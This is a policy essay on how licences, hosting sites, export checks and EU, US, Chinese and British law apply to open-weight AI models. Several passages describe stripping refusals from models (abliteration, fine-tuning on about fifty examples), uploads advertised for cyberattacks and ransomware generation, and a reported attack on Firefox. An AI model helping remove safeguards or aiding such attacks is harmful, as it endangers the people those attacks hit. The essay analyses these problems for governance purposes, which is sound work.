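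A licence does almost nothing to restrain someone who downloads a model anonymously and runs it at home. The developer will probably never learn of a breach, so the chance of detection (*p* in the inequality used earlier for armed groups) is close to zero, and even a severe penalty deters hardly anyone.

Tse and colleagues note that use restrictions can also be lost when somebody uploads an altered version of a model, so an honest company may download that version without learning of them. Some developers impose few restrictions to begin with. OpenAI, for example, published gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not limit what people may use the model for.

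### What hosting sites remove

Most people find open-weight models on a few large sites, which can remove a model or its uploader. The April 2025 version of Hugging Face's content policy allows both. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* shows that uploaders must also take steps beforehand to reduce the risk that a model could produce sexual material about children or support terrorism.

The policy prohibits content designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is unclear whether this covers a general model without refusals. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, whose program Heretic removes refusals, says it turns a model into "an answering machine". Such a model will write malicious code if asked, but its maker may have wanted a model that answers everything.

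Stokel-Walker reported on the news site Transformer that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026). In early October the company took down an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. It left up another altered version by the same uploader, who requires users to accept conditions before opening the files. Other uploaders still advertised models for attacks, and the makers of one claimed to have tested it by generating ransomware.

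Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's question about why it had removed one model and not the others. If it removed the model because of its name, an uploader could avoid removal by choosing a blander name. Judging models by what they can do would be more consistent but would also affect researchers and security testers who use altered models lawfully. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about it.

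Taking down a model whose safeguards have been stripped out can still reduce harm, even if a determined criminal could make the same model. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, distinguishes between a lone criminal who strips out safeguards and a site that distributes the result on a mass scale. A less skilled criminal might never obtain such a model without the site.

GitHub allows material that serves both research and attacks, but GitHub's *Active Malware or Exploits* says that, in rare cases of very widespread abuse, it may restrict a specific item to disrupt an attack in progress. This approach protects legitimate research, but it requires someone to trace an attack to that item, which investigators can seldom do when an attacker runs a model privately.

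A host also has to learn that a model exists. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, anyone can report a model, and the report opens a public discussion on the model's page. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that when journalists asked about tools for making sexual images of real people, the company said it was always working to identify content that broke its rules. The company did not say whether it searched for such tools itself or relied on complaints.

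Removing such models from one host can move them to another. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models of real people. It gave uploaders a short period before the removal. Users organised to save the models and uploaded copies to Hugging Face, where 404 Media later found them, as reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

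A developer that withdraws its own model can also publish a safer replacement, which the UK AI Security Institute suggests may make the old version obsolete sooner. Companies that want a supported, up-to-date model are likely to switch, but someone who prefers the old model because of its weak safeguards has no reason to.

Companies that run models for paying customers, known as *inference providers*, have more control than download sites. They can check customers' identities, examine requests and close accounts. They matter more for larger models, which fewer people can run at home. However, no provider intervened when Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox. A strict provider may also lose customers to a more permissive one.

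### How the United States checks exported arms

Arms exporters have long tried to learn what happens to their goods after delivery. The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers weapons and equipment that American companies sell directly to foreign buyers. Embassy staff may check that the buyer is genuine before a sale, and that the goods reached the stated user after it. If they find a problem, the department can refuse or revoke an export licence and put the company on a watch list.

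Officials choose many of these checks because the sale looks suspicious, so the share with bad results is a poor measure of how often buyers misuse American arms in general. Similarly, an AI developer's banned accounts are a poor guide to how its ordinary customers behave.

Golden Sentry, run by the Defense Department, covers equipment that the US government supplies to other governments. For sensitive items, such as Stinger missiles and night-vision devices, staff compare serial numbers with their records and inspect storage sites. Even these checks can fail in a war. In January 2024, the department's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for about $1 billion (59 per cent) of the $1.7 billion in sensitive equipment sent to Ukraine. An overdue inventory does not mean that equipment was stolen, and the inspector general had not investigated whether any was. Staff could not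 safely visit the front, so Ukrainian forces did some of the counting.

A recipient of model weights can make any number of copies and leave the original file where it should be, so a supplier cannot rule out copying by checking that the file is still there. Counting works for missiles because each can be in only one place. A supplier that delivers 100 and finds 98 knows that two are missing or used.

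| Measure | Missiles | Weights installed at a partner | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting recipients before delivery | Possible | Possible | Not possible |
| Counting what they hold | Reveals losses | Does not reveal copies | Not possible |
| Inspecting security and records | Shows how well they guard the missiles | May reveal copying or misuse, if the records are complete | Not possible |
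| Withholding future supplies | They eventually run out | They keep the old model but miss improvements | They can download whatever the developer publishes next |
| Taking the goods back | Reduces the number in circulation | Leaves any copies | Not possible |

Vetting and the threat to withhold later versions remain useful with a known partner. Inspectors would do better to check who could access the weights, and what the partner's records show about their use, than to look for the file. Golden Sentry has a related limit, since inspectors who find a missile in the right storeroom learn little about how the recipient will use it.

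Encryption might make a stolen copy of a model's weights useless without the key. Tse and colleagues describe early work on models that run only after an authorised processor unlocks the weights. This method would also let a developer end a partner's access by refusing to renew it. Nobody has yet shown that it works for the largest models, and the partner would have to accept a form of control that the Pentagon, for one, has treated as a reason to distrust a supplier.

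## What the law requires of developers, modifiers and hosts

A developer's licence and a hosting site's policy bind only the people who accept them, but a law can bind anyone whose actions it covers and whom a government can enforce it against. The European Union, the United States and China all let developers publish weights, but their laws place duties on different people.

| Law | Whom it binds | Applies from |
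|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Developers and a few modifiers | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Directive 2024/2853 on product liability | Manufacturers, including commercial modifiers | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Hosts | 17 February 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 1 January 2026 |
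| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | 1 January 2027 |
| US Take It Down Act, removal duty | Hosts | 19 May 2026 |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI | Companies offering services to the Chinese public | 15 August 2023 |

### The original developer

The EU's AI Act places its duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose model, normally the developer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission reads the Act. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

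A model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A company outside the EU becomes a provider when it first makes such a model available in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge, and uploading the weights to a public site counts as making it available.

Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, and appoint a representative in the EU if they have no base there. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of open models are exempt from the first three duties but not from the last two.

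To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model without paying. Meta's Llama licence appears not to qualify, because the guidelines rule out conditions based on a company's number of users. A developer may still verify users' identities for safety reasons and forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

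The exemption does not cover models with *systemic risk*, meaning the most advanced models, whose failure or misuse could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate other models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model against attack, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Publishing the weights does not exempt the provider from these duties, but it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing used.

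Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line. A recall cannot reach copies people have already downloaded, so the threat of a fine has to make developers comply before they release open weights.

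The United States has no comparable federal duty. In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights but not to restrict them for the time being. It wrote the report under an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up a voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. This part of the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for publishing a model.

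White House officials told American companies on 4 August that the scheme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The exclusion may make little practical difference, because a voluntary scheme could not have compelled Chinese developers to take part, and the government can test a published model without their help, as CAISI did with GLM-5.3 in September. However, testing after publication comes too late to affect the release.

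The government had still not published its framework by 13 October. Conner (2026) wrote that day in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers. Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, although the order disclaims any licensing power.

State laws go further. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so it covers published weights. A developer must publish a report on a new model's intended uses and restrictions before or when deploying it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of those risks. All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents to the state within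 15 days. New York's RAISE Act places similar duties on large developers and gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

The two laws require disclosure, which can reveal that a developer skipped tests on altered versions but does not make those versions safer. The laws' future is also uncertain. In December 2025 Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too onerous, though Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) points out that his order did not itself cancel any state law.

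A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would also cover developers training models above 10^26 operations. As introduced in July 2026, it would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November one of its sponsors proposed allowing more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The European threshold for systemic risk is a tenth of the American ones, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would face the EU's strictest duties but none of California's.

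China regulates services more than weights. Its Interim Measures apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, and exempt those that develop it without offering it to the public there. Özcan and colleagues note that the measures cover both open and closed models but focus on issues such as content control, intellectual property and users' rights. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

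In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published technical requirements under which a service should refuse at least 95 per cent of test questions that call for refusal. Companies building on another developer's model were to use one registered with the authorities. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. A model that never refuses would fail such a test if a company offered it to the Chinese public, but the test does not apply to a copy that someone runs privately in another country.

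### Export controls on weights

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted any model whose weights had been published, because the department judged that the economic and social benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks at the time. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

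Export controls returned in June 2026, this time on hosted models, when a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the directive required a licence to give any foreign person access to the models, even inside the United States, and that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time.

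The department acted through an unpublished letter, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A second letter on 26 June exempted some trusted partners, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July with additional safeguards. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 during this episode, and the US government could not have disabled downloaded copies of that model by sending a letter.

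Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if they are applied at the right points. One such point is the hardware needed for training. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the Trump administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips on 16 November. The restriction may slow work on the next Chinese model but has no effect on models already in circulation.

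### Whoever modifies the model

Under the AI Act, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification is significant. As a rule of thumb, the guidelines treat a modification as significant if it took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other model.

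A common approximation puts training compute at

6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A hypothetical model with 250 billion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would take about 3 × 10^25 operations to train. The threshold for a modifier is a third of that, or about 10^25. A modifier would have to fine-tune the model on about 6.7 trillion tokens to reach it. Dombrowski and colleagues removed most refusals with about fifty examples. Fine-tuning on even a million tokens would use only 1.5 × 10^18 operations, less than one six-millionth of the threshold.

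Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the most dangerous modifications take the least computing. The European Commission set a high threshold so that ordinary fine-tuning would not bring heavy duties, and it acknowledges that few modifications currently reach it. But the threshold is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether a modification significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could argue that removing a very capable model's safeguards meets this test, although nothing in the guidelines applies it that way.

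The Commission holds modifiers responsible for large changes because the original developer could not reasonably foresee their effect on risk. But developers can easily foresee that somebody will remove a model's refusals, which suggests that they should include this in their own assessment. With a fine-tuning service, it may be unclear who made the change. The guidelines say that control of the weights may be an important factor, and the company running the service controls them.

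A modifier who crosses the threshold must document only the changes and the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the additional duties.

Product liability law, by contrast, compensates victims and sets no computing threshold. Directive 2024/2853 treats software as a product. Even without negligence, the manufacturer must pay for certain kinds of harm caused by a defect, including injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as the manufacturer of the modified version.

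Where product safety rules set no test of their own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. A company that removed a model's refusals and sold access to it would clearly have increased the risk, but it might argue that the developer had foreseen the change. If so, responsibility could stay with the developer.

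The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. Most altered models come from volunteers who charge nothing, so victims would often have no claim against them. The directive also protects only people, not companies, so a business that lost money in a cyberattack could not use it. Gomes similarly argues that liability in general gives commercial actors a reason to be careful but does little about non-commercial misuse.

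American state law rarely applies to modifiers. California counts a developer's later fine-tuning towards the state's threshold, but the heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which excludes nearly everyone who uploads an altered model.

Britain has tried a narrower approach. Its law already prohibits making or possessing indecent images of children, including AI-generated ones. In February 2025 the government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which contained a new offence aimed at the tools used to make them. The offence covers making, adapting, possessing or supplying anything "made or adapted" for creating such images, including electronic data, and carries up to five years in prison. That description fits a model fine-tuned on abuse images but not a general image generator, even if an offender could misuse it, because nobody made or adapted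 the generator for that purpose.

The offence depends on a tool's purpose rather than its computing power, which avoids the gap that Gomes found in the AI Act. Such an offence is easier to draft for abuse images than for hacking, where the same model can serve a criminal and a security tester. A developer that tests whether its model can produce abuse images may break the law if it does produce them, so in November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to the bill allowing authorised organisations to carry out such tests. Britain has no general law on open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues expected an AI bill in 2025, but the government's update on AI in September 2026 did not list one for advanced models.

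### The host

Under the AI Act, a company that develops a model and uploads it to another company's site is still the model's provider, as the European Commission makes clear. Hugging Face therefore does not take on a developer's duties for the millions of models on its site.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to let people report illegal content. Hosts can become liable if they know of such content and do not remove it promptly, but they have no general duty to search for it. A model without refusals is not illegal in itself, so whether these rules help against altered models depends on other laws. A report about a model built to produce child abuse images would be much stronger than one about a general model that answers everything.

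In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most civil claims over material that others post, but not from federal criminal law. Congress wrote it in 1996 with text and images in mind, and how it applies to a downloadable model is less clear.

The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove sexual images, real or AI-generated, that were published without the consent of the person shown, within 48 hours of a valid request. The duty applies to images, so a victim could have a fake picture removed while the model that produced it stayed online. It does not cover the models for generating images of real people that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face.

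### The end user

Someone who uses a model to steal, defraud or break into computers commits the same crime as someone who does so without AI. Trump's June order told the attorney general to give priority to existing laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud when criminals use AI to break into computers. It created no new offences. These laws apply whether the model is open or closed. Their weakness is that a prosecutor must first find the offender.

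China also places a duty on users. Since September 2025, it has required labels on AI-generated material and forbidden people to remove or forge those labels for malicious purposes, or to supply tools for doing so.

Governments can also restrict their own use of a model. The US Department of Homeland Security has excluded DeepSeek's technology from civilian federal agencies. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the Republican chairmen of two House committees urged Congress in November 2026 to keep all Chinese models out of government systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Their investigation found that Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker Anysphere were already using Chinese models. Such a ban would address dependence on Chinese suppliers and hidden flaws in their models, but would not hinder a criminal who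 downloads one.

### The dispute over restriction

On 24 July 2026, 32 companies and organisations published a letter titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Microsoft hosted it, and the first signatories included Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI. The number of signatories grew to more than 70, and then to more than 270 by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

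The letter acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. As summarised in Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), it argues against prohibition because closed models are also risky. If a few companies supply all advanced AI, a fault or decision at one of them can affect everyone who depends on it. The letter also argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. It says lawmakers should use targeted rules against unlawful distillation, because developers also use distillation legitimately.

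Many signatories stand to gain from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), a commentary against restriction, describes giving models away as a familiar and legitimate way to increase demand for something else a company sells. It argues that free models are little threat to the companies that build the best closed models if customers still pay for those, and that customers who switch have decided the extra quality is not worth the price. This answers the complaint that open models undermine investment, but not the complaint that they help criminals.

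Amodei replied within days, disputing the letter's claim about safeguards, CBS News reports. He has also called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models, according to The Straits Times, and suggested that Chinese models violate American rules. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome.

The letter opposes a ban and Amodei proposes a review, so the two positions could in principle coexist. They conflict over models that fail the review. If a closed model fails, its developer can release it to a few vetted customers with extra monitoring until the problem is fixed. Once open weights are published, no later fix reaches every copy, so a binding review would have to stop publication. Supporters of the letter could reasonably call that a prohibition on the most capable open models.

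Tech Policy Press published a position between the two, which called a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but said this did not exempt their developers from duties to reduce foreseeable risks. The EU's rules on systemic risk take much the same position. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked American lawmakers to preserve access to open weights, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

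Another objection is that restrictions would be ineffective. An article on Just Security argues that shutting down American work on open models would not slow China and would push governments, universities and start-ups elsewhere towards Chinese models. Another article on the site adds that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check every user, while doing little about misuse at home. These arguments are strong against the United States acting alone, but weaker against rules that, like the EU's, apply to every model sold in a market, whatever its origin.

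Gomes also expects restriction to drive users towards unsupervised systems and foreign suppliers, citing the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He would rather govern the hardware, with chips that record what people train on them and limits on unverified computing. But the smuggling also counts against his proposal, since it shows people evading hardware controls. Removing refusals from a moderate-sized model also takes only one processor, and Gomes accepts that older chips without such features would remain in use.

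### One model in four countries

Suppose that in January 2027 a company in China publishes the 250-billion-weight model from the earlier example. A volunteer in Britain removes its refusals and uploads the result to an American hosting site. Someone in France downloads it and uses it to break into a hospital's computers, and the resulting delay in treatment injures a patient.

The Chinese company made its model available in the EU in the course of business, so the AI Act applies. The model was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, so the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk, and the open-source exemption does not cover such models. The Commission could fine the company if it had failed to notify the Commission, test the model or reduce the risks, but the attack alone would not prove any of these failures. A fine would be hard to collect if the company had no business in Europe. The model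 is below California's threshold for training compute, and China's measures govern the company's service to the Chinese public, not a copy of the model in France.

The British volunteer used far too little computing power to become a provider under the Commission's rule of thumb. The offence for abuse-image tools does not apply, because nobody adapted this model for that purpose. The volunteer may still be at risk under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, which makes it a crime to supply a program or data believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. That belief would be easier to prove if the volunteer had advertised the model for attacks than if the page had only called it uncensored.

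The American host is not a provider either. If it serves users in the EU, it must consider reports of illegal content, but a report that this model lacks refusals would not by itself show that the model is illegal. Section 230 would give the host a defence against many civil claims in American courts. Once French police told the host about the attack, it could remove the model's page under its own policy, but other copies of the model would remain.

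The person in France has committed a crime under French law and is the only one of the four whose liability is clear. The hospital and the patient could both sue, but the police may never identify the offender, who may also have no money.

The patient might then sue the Chinese company under the French law that implements the product liability directive. The hospital could not, since the directive does not compensate organisations. The patient would have to show that publishing the model was a commercial activity, that the model was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A court might hold that software which did what its user asked was not defective. It might instead hold that people are entitled to expect safeguards that a volunteer cannot remove with a free program. Almost no open-weight model on the market would meet that standard.
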